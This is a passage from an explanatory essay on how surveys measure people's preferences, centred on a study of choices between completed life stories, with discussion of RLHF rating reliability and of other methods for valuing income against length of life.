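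If asking people what they want helps to form their preferences, the asker's job changes. Gregory and colleagues say that survey designers should work like architects, building a defensible expression of value, rather than like archaeologists uncovering what is already there. Slovic describes how the philosopher MacLean applied this point to medicine. Many doctors see informed consent as a division of labour in which the doctor supplies the facts and the patient supplies the values. That division no longer holds if the doctor's explanation helps to form the patient's values. MacLean thinks the doctor should then help consciously, while taking care not to dominate, though he had no simple rules for doing so. An AI that questions Anna about her future would be in the doctor's position, but it would be asking about far more than one operation.

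Slovic is fairly optimistic about preferences that people construct with care. A patient who weighs reasons and works out a rationale may find the consequences easier to accept. Several rationales could be equally legitimate, which would make the AI's task less definite. If Anna could legitimately arrive at either of two preferences about the rest of her life, an AI that helps her reach one has not made a mistake, but we can't say it merely found out what she wanted.

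### What do ratings of AI outputs contain?

This question already matters for training language models. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI researchers have spent years studying how to learn from people's ratings and combine them, but very little time on whether the ratings express preferences at all. The paper accepts that many ratings do, especially when one output is clearly better than another. Its concern is with ratings on questions of value, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

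They divide ratings into four kinds and illustrate them with PRISM, a dataset in which some people rated the same exchange with an AI more than once on a 100-point scale. In 44 cases, a person's ratings of the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classify these cases as follows.

- Non-attitudes, in which the person has no view but answers anyway: 25 cases. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
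- Constructed preferences, in which the person builds a view from whatever seems important at the time: 14 cases. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive.
- Measurement artefacts, in which the rating reflects a failure of the task: 4 cases. In one, the AI merely repeated the user's words, and the same person rated this at 47 and at 1.
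- Genuine preferences that have not fully settled: 1 case, with ratings of 63 and 85 for an AI that agreed with a statement about people who lead insurrections.

The proportions are less informative than they seem. Ghafouri and colleagues found almost no genuine preferences, but they looked only among inconsistent cases, where few would be expected. They also used the content of an exchange to decide between the first two kinds. For example, they counted an inconsistent rating of a greeting as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people nothing to have a view about. Their finding that all the inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes follows largely from that rule. The data do show that some people give very different ratings to exactly the same text.

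Wording also affected people's ratings. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, one person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of requests that differed only in wording, a person's two ratings differed by 15 points or less 71% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. This is fairly good evidence of stable preferences compared with the bets in Las Vegas, but the inconsistency could be a problem for a developer who has only a few ratings of each request.

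Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether the inconsistency affects the combined ratings. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and leaving out the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. They take this as evidence that inconsistency pushes the results towards permissiveness instead of averaging out. Part of the gap could arise because raters who give nearly every request close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent, whatever they think about harm. They also acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting raters by consistency would produce a better model.

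Ghafouri and colleagues propose building checks into the collection of ratings. Developers would repeat some items, reword others and vary the order. Depending on the results, they would leave out non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions where people are constructing preferences, repair faulty tasks, and train on the ratings that pass. Full checks on everything would be expensive, but the researchers think even a small set of repeated items would help.

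One objection is that a better statistical model would be enough. If someone picks A over B 75% of the time, we can train on that as a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often reasonable for constructed preferences, because the variation comes from considerations that matter to the person. They object to using the same model when there is no preference, or when the variation follows features that the AI should ignore, such as which answer came first. The same distinction matters for life stories. The statistical model behind the completed-life survey assumes that people answer as if at random some of the time, and it treats someone torn between Mia's love of music and Ryan's marriage the same as someone who has stopped reading.

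Consistency checks also can't detect when people interpret the same question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both would pass every check if they applied their own meaning consistently. Similarly, when people say which life they would prefer for themselves, one may be thinking about how happy she would be and another about what she would be proud of. An AI would have to ask them what they had in mind, because it couldn't learn this from any number of repeated choices.

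### Training people to answer in a particular way

Most researchers treat the influence of a question on people's choices as a problem, but Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to use it in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. An algorithm that learns from people's choices has to assume how their values lead to those choices, and the assumption may be wrong. The researchers tried to get people to choose in the way the algorithm assumes, rather than changing the algorithm to suit people.

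Participants compared short stretches of a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. One common assumption is that people prefer the stretch with the higher score so far, which researchers call partial return. Another is that people prefer the stretch with the lower regret, which is the one that departs less from the best possible play. The two assumptions imply different preferences when one vehicle picks up coins while wandering and the other heads straight for the destination but hasn't reached it yet.

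Displaying either partial return or regret next to each stretch moved people's choices towards the number shown, in groups of about 40. Teaching people to calculate the number also moved their choices towards it, in groups of 10. When people learned the method in one game and applied it in another, the training still worked for partial return but had no significant effect for regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out, and note that people's choices already roughly followed regret before the training.

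Changing only the question had smaller effects. In groups of nine, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices significantly towards partial return compared with "Which path do you prefer?", but "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not move them significantly towards regret. In a version of the game with chance events, a question meant to draw attention to expected results had the unintended effect of moving people significantly towards regret. Because the groups were so small, the null results are weak evidence of no effect, and the size of the effects is uncertain. Still, the experiments show that a designer who rewords a question to get a particular kind of answer may get another kind.

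None of this required the participants' values to change, because the researchers had told them what everything in the game was worth. The researchers could check whether an algorithm had learned the right values because they had set those values themselves, which they could not do in a survey about lives. But this also limits what the experiments show about people like Anna, whose values nobody can set. Anna might read two life stories, one about a man who spends his savings on lottery tickets and wins, and one about a man who saves carefully and retires on a modest pension. She might choose the winner's life if asked which she would prefer for herself, and the saver's if asked which man lived more sensibly. An AI that based its advice on her first answer would tell her to buy lottery tickets.

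## How do choices between two life stories show what people trade off?

Abdel Haq and colleagues asked the same question throughout their survey, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?", and varied the lives. Someone who picks a long life on a modest income over a shorter, richer one gives some evidence about her marginal rate of substitution, or how much of one good (such as income) she would give up for a little more of another (such as years of life). One choice is weak evidence because any two life stories differ in dozens of ways, so the researchers varied a few features at random and looked for patterns across nearly 30,000 choices.

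### How the researchers built the stories

A research assistant wrote 28 stories by early November 2022, before language models were in wide use, and the researchers edited them. Half are about women and half about men. Each runs to three to five paragraphs and gives the person's job, household income, marriage and children, age at death and cause of death, along with hobbies, friendships and volunteer work. These stories served as templates, in which a computer varied five features:

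- Age at death, from 60 to 90, with every age equally likely.
- Annual household income, from two thirds to four thirds of a typical amount for the person's occupation. If $60,000 is typical, the story could give anything from $40,000 to $80,000.
- Year of death, from 2000 to 2019. The researchers left out later years because they might remind readers of Covid or of people they had recently lost. Together with the age at death, this fixes the year of birth.
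- Hardship at work. In a quarter of the pairs, one of the two stories contained a sentence about something like stress, irregular hours or a career setback. In Mia's story, this is the sentence about her lack of privacy on tour and her arguments with her brothers.
- Good health. In a separately chosen quarter of the pairs, one story mentioned that the person had been healthy before the final illness. Mia, for example, "was seldom ill".

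Mia's and Ryan's stories did not appear in the survey. The researchers published them as illustrations and kept the survey's stories private, so that the language models they were also testing would be less likely to have seen them. Both people in a pair also had to be of the same sex, so the results can rank the 14 women's lives against one another, and the 14 men's, but can't rank a life like Mia's against one like Ryan's.

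The researchers also varied some sentences to test what affected people's answers. Half of the respondents read stories with one more or one fewer sentence about either money and possessions, such as Mia's cowboy boots, or relationships and experiences, such as her evenings playing old favourites with her brothers. If an extra sentence about possessions made people give more weight to income, that would suggest they were partly forming their preferences as they read. In half of the pairs, both stories also had a filler sentence, to test whether length made a difference. The companion paper *Living Large or Long?* reports the results of these tests. Across all variations in sentences, ages, incomes, dates and order, the survey used 21,270 different pairs.

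### Who answered

The researchers recruited Americans in March and April 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person saw six pairs of life stories and chose one life from each pair. The researchers told participants that all incomes were before tax and in today's money, and offered them 25 cents for each correct answer to questions about the stories. Of the 3,746 people who finished, the researchers excluded 595 for spending less than 30 seconds on at least one pair, and about 100 more for failing checks meant to catch people who had an AI answer for them. The median remaining respondent spent 2.2 minutes on each pair.

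In one of the AI checks, people read an instruction early in the survey on how to answer a much later question. OpenAI's Operator, an AI agent that can use a web browser, failed this check in all four trials, though the researchers accept that a more sophisticated agent might have passed.

Four weeks later, 2,162 of the respondents gave usable answers to six more pairs, including one they had already seen. The main analysis excludes people whose personal details the researchers could not match to census data, which leaves 29,748 choices by 2,907 people.

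The people who answered this online survey were younger and more educated than American adults overall. Only 23% were over 52, compared with 42% of American adults, and 55% had a bachelor's degree, compared with 36%. The researchers gave more weight to people from under-represented groups, which raised the share over 52 to 35% and lowered the share with a bachelor's degree to 41%. Older and less educated people still count for somewhat less than they should. The researchers describe the weights as broadly stable, since only 21 people, or 0.7% of the sample, had more than ten times the average weight.

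### What one choice implies

Suppose that Anna, the nurse, chooses between two lives that are identical except for income and age at death. In life A she earns $60,000 a year and dies at 80. In life B she earns $80,000 a year and dies at 70. We can give her a simple utility function:

utility = a × ln(income) + b × ln(age at death)

The weights a and b show how much she cares about each. Using logarithms (ln) means that equal percentage changes count equally, so a rise in income from $40,000 to $60,000 adds as much utility as a rise from $60,000 to $90,000. If Anna chooses life A, then:

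a × ln(60,000) + b × ln(80) > a × ln(80,000) + b × ln(70)

b × ln(80/70) > a × ln(80,000/60,000)

b/a > 0.288/0.134, or about 2.15

The ratio b/a is roughly the percentage of her income that Anna would give up for a 1% longer life. Her choice implies that she would give up at least about 2.15%. If she then chooses $80,000 and death at 70 over $60,000 and death at 74, her ratio is below about 5.2, by the same calculation. More choices could narrow the range. We could never find a and b separately from her choices, because doubling both would leave all of them the same.

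Real answers are harder to interpret. Anna might misread an age, or choose differently on a bad day, and then no single ratio would fit all her choices. The stories also always differ in more than the numbers. If she chose Mia's life over that of a richer woman who died younger, she might have chosen it for the music rather than the extra years.

### From many choices to an average trade-off

Abdel Haq and colleagues dealt with both problems by fitting one statistical model to everyone's choices. The model predicts the chance that someone chooses one story in a pair over the other from the differences between them in log income, log age at death, hardship, good health and year of birth. It also accounts for which story came first and includes a number for each of the 28 stories that represents how attractive its text is when everything else is equal.

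This works because the details of the lives vary at random. In ordinary life, musicians may earn less than accountants and also die at different ages, so it is hard to tell which difference people care about. In the survey, a musician was as likely to die at 62 as at 88. Suppose 45% of readers choose a musician's life when she dies young and 60% choose it when she dies old. Across many readers, differences in her income and in the lives she is paired with should average out, so we can attribute the extra 15 percentage points to her age at death.

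Dividing the model's coefficient on log age by its coefficient on log income gives an average version of Anna's b/a. Dividing a story's effect by the same income coefficient expresses the story's value in terms of income. A story with a value of 0.5 is as attractive, compared with the average story, as having about 65% more income. But there are only 28 stories, and each combines a career, a family, a place, some hobbies and a cause of death, so the researchers could not work out which of these made a story attractive.

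The researchers use ratios between effects because random answering doesn't change them. Suppose that, among people who always answer according to their preferences, a 10% higher income makes a story 1 percentage point more likely to be chosen, and a 10% longer life makes it 5 points more likely. If a fifth of all answers were instead coin tosses, which don't depend on income or lifespan, both effects would shrink by a fifth, to 0.8 and 4 points, but their ratio would still be 5.

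Choices between two life stories no longer show what people trade off if careless people pay attention to only one feature. Someone in a hurry might compare only the two ages and choose the longer life. Enough answers like this would raise the coefficient on age relative to the one on income, and the survey would overstate how much income people would give up to live longer. These answers are hard to distinguish from those of someone who has thought about it and does want to live as long as possible.

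The ratio also gives more weight to people who respond strongly to the numbers, so it isn't quite the average of people's individual ratios. Suppose one person's effects are 1 point for income and 2 for age, and another's are 3 and 18. Their own ratios are 2 and 6, which average 4. The model would average their effects first, getting 2 for income and 10 for age, which gives a ratio of 5.

### Which features affected people's choices

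Age at death, income and hardship at work all had statistically significant effects on people's choices. The published results show how precisely each effect was estimated but not how large it was, because the researchers scaled every human coefficient to 1 to compare a language model's answers with it. The standard error in this table is the typical size of the error due to limited sample size.

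| Feature | Standard error as a share of the estimated effect | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Age at death | 6% | Yes |
| Income | 14% | Yes |
| Hardship at work | 20% | Yes |
| Which story came first | 23% | Yes |
| Year of birth | 69% | No |
| Good health | 137% | No |

The estimated trade-off between income and age is less certain than the estimate in either row, because it combines the errors of both. If those errors are unrelated, the standard error of the ratio is about 15%, so the true ratio could be 30% higher or lower than the estimate.

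The result for good health is too imprecise to show whether mentioning it made a life more attractive. The data are compatible with anything from nearly four times the estimated effect to a sizeable effect in the opposite direction. This isn't evidence that people don't care about health. The sentences about it were easy to overlook. Ryan's, for example, says that he and his wife stayed in shape by mountain biking. Readers also never compared a healthy life with a sick one, because the stories without such a sentence didn't describe anyone as ill.

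The order of the two stories affected people's choices, which is a clearer sign of a problem. Because of the scaling, we can't tell how large this effect was or whether people favoured the first story or the second. It should bias the estimated trade-offs very little, because longer and richer lives were as likely to come first as second. It matters more for measuring consistency, because the pair that people saw again in the second survey kept all its original randomisations, apparently including the order. Someone who always chose the first story would therefore look perfectly consistent.

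### Separating noise from disagreement

When two people choose different lives, they may want different things, or one of them may have answered carelessly. The researchers used the repeated pairs to estimate how much of the disagreement came from each cause.

Suppose that everyone has a fixed preference between the two lives in a pair. A person answers according to it most of the time, but with probability r she tosses a coin instead. The chance that she follows her preference both times she sees the pair is (1 − r)², and in that case her answers match. Otherwise at least one answer is a coin toss, and her answers match half the time. Matching answers therefore exceed mismatched ones by (1 − r)² of all cases. When both options are about equally popular, as they were here, this difference equals the correlation between the two answers. The researchers found a correlation of 0.489, so:

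(1 − r)² = 0.489

r = 1 − √0.489, or about 0.30

This is where the estimate of 30% random answers comes from. Half of those random answers match the person's preference by chance, so on this model people picked the life they liked less about 15% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues cite work by Belzil and Jagelka showing that this pattern can arise when people decide how much effort to put into their answers.

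The correlation between the choices of two different people who saw the same pair was only 0.217. If everyone had the same preferences, two people would agree with each other as often as one person agrees with herself, and this correlation would also be 0.489. It is lower because people's preferences differ. Dividing 0.217 by 0.489 gives 0.444, the correlation we would expect between different people if nobody ever chose at random.

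If we first suppose that the same share of people, m, prefers the less popular life in every pair, then two people agree when both are in the majority or both are in the minority. The probability that they agree exceeds the probability that they disagree by (1 − 2m)², and setting this equal to 0.444 gives a minority of about 17%. But some pairs must divide people more than others, so the researchers assumed that the split varies across pairs according to a symmetric beta distribution, which can describe anything from near-unanimity to even splits. The curve that fits their data has many one-sided pairs and fewer close ones, with an average minority of 20%. Random answers would make the observed split about 71 to 29 instead of 80 to 20.

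The 20% estimate depends somewhat on the exact shape. If people were unanimous about some pairs and evenly divided about all the others, the same two correlations would imply an average minority of 28%. As long as the rest of the model is right, every possible shape gives an average minority between 17% and 28%. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty, because there were so many different pairs that few people saw the same one. The standard error of the 20% estimate is 3.6 percentage points.

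A more important assumption is that everyone is equally careless. Suppose instead that 49% of respondents always follow their preferences and 51% always choose at random. The correlation between a person's two answers would still be 0.489. But the chance that two different people are both careful would be only 0.489², or about 0.24. To produce a correlation of 0.217 between different people's answers, the careful people would have to agree on almost everything, with an average minority below 5%. The same data are therefore consistent with either moderate noise and real disagreement or much more noise and hardly any disagreement.

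The extreme version is unlikely, because the researchers had already removed people who rushed, and those who remained answered other questions fairly consistently. For example, they rated how well "Living a long life is very important to me" described them from 0 to 10, and their ratings in the two surveys had a correlation of 0.785, which would be surprising if half of them were answering at random. Still, some people surely read more carefully than others, which would make the estimate of disagreement too high. The estimate would also be too high if people remembered their earlier answers, and too low if they changed their minds between the surveys.

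If the 20% estimate is about right, an AI that gave everyone the life most people prefer would be wrong about one person in five on an average pair. To do better, it would have to learn something about the individual.

The agreement between different people also limits how well anyone could predict choices from the stories alone. A formula that ignores who is answering can explain at most 21.7% of the variation in choices, which is the correlation between different people. The researchers' model explained about 20%, close to this limit, which suggests that adding up the values of a story's text, income and length misses little. If extra years were worth much more in a happy marriage than in a lonely life, for instance, a simple sum would probably do worse. However, the limit is uncertain and could be as high as about 30%.

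### How much income for a longer life?

The companion paper, by Chandra, Jagelka, Luttmer and Schwartzstein, is supposed to estimate these trade-offs. Their abstract for a September 2024 talk reported that the typical respondent would give up about 7% of income to live 1% longer. Their abstract for a talk that November gave the same figure, but expressed it as a share of average annual income. Both talks took place before the 2025 survey, so the figure must come from earlier data. The University of Vienna's *Research talk with Tomáš Jagelka* (2026), which announced a presentation of the paper in March, gave no estimate. Abdel Haq and colleagues still listed the paper as an unpublished manuscript in May 2026, and it does not seem to have come out since. The 7% is therefore an early estimate that may change in the final paper.

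If the ratio b/a is 7, someone who earns $60,000 a year and would die at 80 would give up about $5,000 a year to die at 81 instead. Over forty years of work, that comes to $200,000 for one more year of life. She would choose life A over life B without much hesitation. The income in life B would have to be about $153,000 a year, rather than $80,000, to make up for dying at 70 instead of 80.

The formula becomes less believable when the differences are large. With a ratio of 7, dying at 60 would be as good as dying at 90 only if it came with 17 times the income, or more than $1 million a year instead of $60,000. Perhaps some people would want that much, but the incomes in a pair could differ by at most a factor of ten, so respondents never faced such a trade.

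According to the abstracts, people also differed a great deal in how much income they would give up, and the usual demographic categories accounted for relatively little of this. So an AI could not learn much about Anna's trade-off from knowing that she is a woman in her thirties, and would have to ask her. But even people who took both surveys made only twelve choices, one of them a repeat, and about 30% of answers may have been random. That is enough data to estimate a typical trade-off from thousands of people, but it leaves a wide range of possible trade-offs for any one person.

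People's trade-offs were correlated with their stated attitudes to income and health, which is some evidence that the individual differences are real rather than noise. However, both measures rely on survey answers and could share some of the same biases. The 2025 survey asked similar attitude questions, including whether people would rather have "a longer life with fewer luxuries" than a shorter one with more material comforts, to which the average answer was 6.9 out of 10.

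### What finished lives leave out

Readers of completed-life stories don't have to judge small risks of death, but for the same reason their choices don't show how they feel about risk. Suppose Anna has a ratio of 7 and a fixed income, and can choose between dying at 75 for certain and a coin toss between dying at 60 and dying at 90. If her utility is ln(income) + 7 × ln(age), the coin toss is only as good as dying at about 73, so she should choose the certain 75. If her utility is income × age⁷, the coin toss is as good as dying at about 82, so she should choose the coin toss. Both functions rank all certain lives in the same order, so we couldn't learn which one is hers from any number of choices between completed lives. We would need to offer her lotteries, as Ramsey and von Neumann and Morgenstern did. Most of the decisions that economists hope to inform with this research, such as where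 to set speed limits, are about risk.

A real future can also still change, unlike the lives in these stories. If Anna retrains as a midwife and dislikes it, she can go back to nursing. She may value a career partly because it leaves her other options, but a story about someone who stayed in one job until she retired doesn't show what else that person could have done. The reader also doesn't have to make the decisions along the way, or live through years of not knowing how things will turn out.

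Judging by their ages and years of death, everyone in the stories was also born between 1910 and 1959. Readers born in 1990 were therefore choosing between lives they could not have had, in a world with different jobs, medicine and expectations of women. Nobody in the stories died before 60, so the survey doesn't directly measure how much people would give up to avoid dying at 30, which may be among their strongest preferences.

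Finally, choosing between fictional people has no consequences for anyone. This may make the answers less careful, but it can also remove a distortion. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, by Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, gives the example of Norma, who has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She always splits it equally because she doesn't want to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing, but she secretly wishes someone else would decide and give her everything. None of her own choices can directly reveal this wish. Abdel Haq and colleagues set such cases aside in their formal model, and the problem is probably smaller when the only people affected are fictional. It would be harder to avoid if Anna were choosing her own future. If she turned down a job abroad because she couldn't bring herself to leave her mother, she might still have been relieved if the hospital had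 sent her without asking.

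## Do other ways of asking about lives give the same answers?

If Anna would rather live long on a modest income than die younger and richer, her answers should show this in more than one kind of survey. Researchers have asked people to improve one part of their own lives at the expense of another, to say whether they would accept poverty in exchange for extra years of life, to rank lives described by only four facts, and to rate lives with different endings. Two methods can give the same answer about what matters more to people but different answers about how much more. An AI advising Anna on a better-paid job that might shorten her life would need to know how much more a long life matters to her than a higher income.

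### Which parts of life people most want to improve

Benjamin and colleagues compared 126 aspects of life selected from a list of more than 2,000. They recruited Americans in 2022 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Respondents rated three aspects of their lives over the past year, then, for each pair of aspects, chose between a change to one and a change to the other. Anna might rate her sleep at 58 and her financial security at 68, and then choose between 4 more points of sleep and 5 more points of financial security. In roughly half of the choices, both options were losses, and respondents picked the one they minded less. They could also say that a choice made no sense, for example because one aspect couldn't change without the other.

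From these choices the researchers estimated marginal utilities, or how much people value one more point of each aspect. They assumed that every point within such a small change is worth the same. Anna therefore picks sleep if

4 × M(sleep) > 5 × M(security)

which means that she values a point of sleep more than 1.25 times as much as a point of financial security. The statistical model gives each respondent her own marginal utilities, which vary around an average for each aspect. Unlike the model behind the completed-life survey, it also lets some people make larger random errors than others, so consistent people count for more.

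Respondents made over a million choices, but the ranking of all 126 aspects comes from 574,282 choices by the 896 people who completed nine blocks of questions. Aspects to do with family, financial security and health came out on top, typically at 5 to 20 times the average. Status came near the bottom, and so did "You doing your duty", in 103rd place, and "You feeling generous", in 107th. The researchers also had a computer group the aspects by the similarity of their descriptions. Some of the groups had these average marginal utilities, on a scale where the average aspect is 1:

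| Group of aspects | Average value of one more point |
|---|---|
| Family health and well-being | 4.17 |
| Love and relationships | 3.60 |
| Financial security | 2.70 |
| Sleep | 1.04 |
| Social justice | 0.24 |
| Social trust | 0.21 |

The order of the aspects hardly depends on the details of the method. Measuring changes in standard deviations instead of points left it almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.992. Removing whatever social desirability could explain changed it slightly more, with a rank correlation of 0.94 with the original order. The researchers also asked people from the same pool about each aspect directly. Answers to "How important is this aspect to you?" had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithms of the marginal utilities. The correlation was 0.87 when the question was how valuable a little more would be, and 0.93 when it was how much people would give up to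 get more.

However, marginal utility rose by roughly the same factor with each step up the importance scale, rather than by the same amount. If that factor were 3, an aspect rated two steps higher would be worth nine times as much. An AI that took Anna's ratings at face value would therefore greatly underestimate how much more she cares about her health than about her status.

Asking an open question can change even the order in which aspects rank. Benjamin and colleagues point to a 2021 Pew Research Center survey that asked people what makes their lives meaningful. Family came first there too, but work came second, though aspects of work did rather poorly in the trade-offs. People who already have meaningful work can name it as a source of meaning without wanting much more of it. Consistent with this, people with a high level of an aspect often valued further gains less. This decline tended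 to be steeper for aspects where respondents thought that people who didn't want more already had plenty (a correlation of 0.41).

### How much income people would give up to live longer

In *For Shorter or Poorer*, Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025) asked nearly 20,000 people in Colombia, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to imagine having a painless disease that would kill them in 4, 10 or 20 years. A drug would give them between 1 and 40 extra years, but it was so expensive that they and their households would spend the rest of their lives in poverty, by the standards of their country.

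Suppose Anna has ten years left and the drug would add another ten. She can have 10 years at her present income or 20 in poverty. If she takes the drug, she must think that a year in poverty is at least half as good as a year at her present income. We can write θ for the share of a year's value that she loses by spending it in poverty. If θ is 0, poverty costs her nothing, and if it is 1, poverty is as bad as being dead. With D years left and N extra years on offer, and if she doesn't care less about later years, she takes the drug if

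(D + N) × (1 − θ) > D

θ < N/(D + N)

Across all countries, the mean estimate of θ was 0.71 and the median was 0.95. Country medians ranged from 0.64 in Nigeria to 0.97 in Colombia. Decerf and colleagues conclude that θ is at least 0.5, which means people would accept at most about two years in poverty for each extra year of life. At their benchmark of 0.75, people would accept 1.33 years.

The median is hard to take literally. The most generous offer in the survey was 40 extra years for someone with four left, which people would accept only if their θ was below 0.91. A median of 0.95 therefore implies that more than half of people would choose four years at their present income over 44 years in poverty. Some may really prefer this, but others may have refused to consider poverty on any terms, or have been thinking of their families, who would become poor too.

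In another version of the question, the drug cost half of the household's income. About a third of the people in the second wave of the survey said that losing half their income would make them poor. Their median was 0.56, far below 0.95, although for them the two outcomes should be fairly similar. Decerf and colleagues treat the figure as a lower bound, partly because respondents may have planned to work more or draw on their savings. The word "poverty" may also have put people off. Respondents who first saw photographs of poor households in their country gave much the same answers as everyone else, so being unable to picture poverty probably wasn't why people refused.

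An older study used a format closer to the life stories. Adler and Dolan (2008), in *Introducing a "Different Lives" Approach to the Valuation of Health and Well-Being*, asked 40 students in London and 32 in Philadelphia to rank lives that differed in four ways:

- Life expectancy was 65 or 75.
- The person could move around freely or found it hard without assistance.
- The person was in a good mood 80% or 95% of the time.
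- Income was £30,000 or £45,000 in London, and $100,000 or $300,000 in Philadelphia.

These make 16 possible lives. The students gave most weight to health, then to happiness, with income and life expectancy well behind. But Adler and Dolan warn that the weights depend on the levels they chose. If the shorter lives had ended at 50, life expectancy would presumably have mattered more. Health had an unclear effect in the completed-life survey, but that survey never compared a healthy life with a sick one, so the two results don't conflict.

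We can adjust for the chosen levels of income and length of life using the formula from the completed-life survey, utility = a × ln(income) + b × ln(age at death). In Philadelphia, the weight of 1.202 on ten extra years gives b = 1.202/ln(75/65), and the weight of 1.095 on tripling income gives a = 1.095/ln(3). The ratio b/a is about 8.4 in Philadelphia, close to the early completed-life estimate of 7, but only 1.7 in London.

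We can compare these results with the drug question by asking how much longer a life would have to be to make up for having half the income.

| Method | Extra length needed |
|---|---|
| Completed-life stories (early estimate) | 10% |
| Ranking lives, students in Philadelphia | 9% |
| Ranking lives, students in London | about 50% |
| Drug at half of income, people it would make poor | about 130% of the remaining years |

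The comparison is rough, because the student samples were tiny and people who would become poor have more to lose from a fall in income. But in the full sample, 39% to 78% of people, depending on the country, would give up half their income for a remaining life 50% longer. By the completed-life estimate, nearly everyone with average preferences should accept that offer. Nationality doesn't explain the gap either, since Americans in the last row of the table needed about 150%.

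Two differences between the methods seem more likely to matter. Someone who turns down the drug is protecting her own household's income, whereas someone who picks a poorer character in a story gives up no income of her own. Some people comparing two stories may also have simply picked the longer life. We can't tell from evidence on smaller risks which method is closer to the truth, because when Decerf and colleagues estimated θ from estimates of what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying, they got values from 0.04 to 0.94, depending on their other assumptions.

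### Do people choose what they expect to make them happier?

Anna might want money, health and a long life only because she expects them to make her happy. In *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?* (2010), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues tested this idea on 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a national telephone survey and 633 students at Cornell University. In one scenario, one job pays $80,000 and allows 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while another pays $140,000 and allows about 6 hours. The researchers asked participants which job would give them a happier life and which they would choose. In some versions, different people answered the two questions, so that nobody would feel a need to make their answers match.

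Across all scenarios, people's choices agreed with their predictions of happiness 83% of the time, but this ranged from well below 50% to above 95% depending on the situation and the survey. Agreement was lowest in scenarios that resembled important decisions in students' lives, such as choosing between a sociable college and a highly selective one. People were also more likely to choose an option with more money than to predict that it would make them happier. Mistaken beliefs about what income brings can't explain this, because the researchers compared choices with people's own predictions. Sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status helped explain choices even after accounting for predicted happiness.

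Predicted happiness was still by far the best single predictor of choice in these scenarios. Yet in the trade-offs between 126 aspects, a point of happiness or life satisfaction was worth only about 1.6 to 2 times as much as a point of the average aspect, well behind family and health. These results are compatible because the questions differ. When Anna judges which job would give her a happier life, she includes the effects of the sleep and the money on her happiness. When she chooses between a point of happiness and a point of health, everything else stays fixed, so she no longer counts the happiness that good health brings.

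The conflicting results on status are harder to reconcile. Status helped to explain choices between jobs and colleges, but came near the bottom when respondents had to choose it by name. People may be reluctant to say that they want status. Respondents thought that having a high income compared with the people around them was among the aspects others would be most likely to play down wanting.

Adler and Dolan's method avoids the problem of predicting happiness, because each description states how happy the person is. The other three facts all had significant effects, though students who cared only about happiness should have ignored them. But the students may have assumed that a richer or healthier person's good moods would be better. In *Would You Choose to be Happy?*, Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos later gave similar choices to nearly 13,000 people in the United Kingdom and the United States,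 using several kinds of happiness and adding family, career success and education to the other goods. Benjamin and colleagues cite this study among the evidence that people will give up happiness for other things, and often value those things more.

### Starting from the life one has

The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar point in 1974. He imagined an experience machine that would guarantee someone complete happiness for the rest of her life, without her ever knowing that her experiences weren't real. He argued that if she would refuse to be connected, she must care about something besides happiness.

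But she might refuse because connecting means leaving the life she knows. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. Someone who refuses to enter because she wants a real life should also want to leave, but many people chose to stay. This suggests that refusing to enter is weaker evidence of a desire for reality than it seems. It doesn't show that the people who stayed care only about happiness, since someone who has spent her whole life in the machine has her friends and memories there.

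The drug question has the same weakness, because people who refuse the drug keep their present income. So Decerf and colleagues also asked which of two whole lives people in their country would choose: one spent entirely in poverty and ending at 75, or one free from poverty and ending at 50. Neither is the respondent's current life, and 67% expected people to choose the shorter one. Asked whether someone like themselves, with ten years left, would accept poverty to live five years longer, 69% said no. The reluctance to accept poverty therefore doesn't seem to come only from having a present income to keep. But these answers are predictions about other people, and the questions still use the word "poverty".

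### How a life's ending changes its rating

The length of a life can matter much less when people rate lives than when they choose between them. In three studies reported in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (Diener, Wirtz and Oishi, 2001), people largely ignored how long a life lasted and gave its ending a great deal of weight. They rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly above the same life with some mildly pleasant years added, which the researchers called the James Dean effect, after the film star who died young. They also rated a terrible life as more desirable when it had extra years that were still bad but less so. The researchers named this effect after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the Russian writer who survived the Soviet labour camps.

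Neither effect would occur if people added up the good and bad in each year. Suppose someone has 30 wonderful years, each worth 10, followed by five mild years, each worth 4. The mild years raise the total from 300 to 320 but lower the average from 10 to about 9.1. If the years are bad instead, worth −10 and −4, the five milder years make the total worse but the average better. People who judge a life by its average year, or by how it ends, would give the ratings the researchers found.

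In the completed-life survey, by contrast, age at death had the most precisely estimated effect of any feature. This may be because people saw two lives side by side and could compare the ages. It is also possible that age mattered because nothing in those stories marked the extra years as worse than the earlier ones, whereas Diener and his colleagues added years that were clearly milder. Researchers could separate these explanations by having people rate the survey's stories one at a time, with and without a mild final decade. The answer would matter to someone like Anna, who has to decide how much to give up now for extra years in her eighties that may be pleasant but limited.

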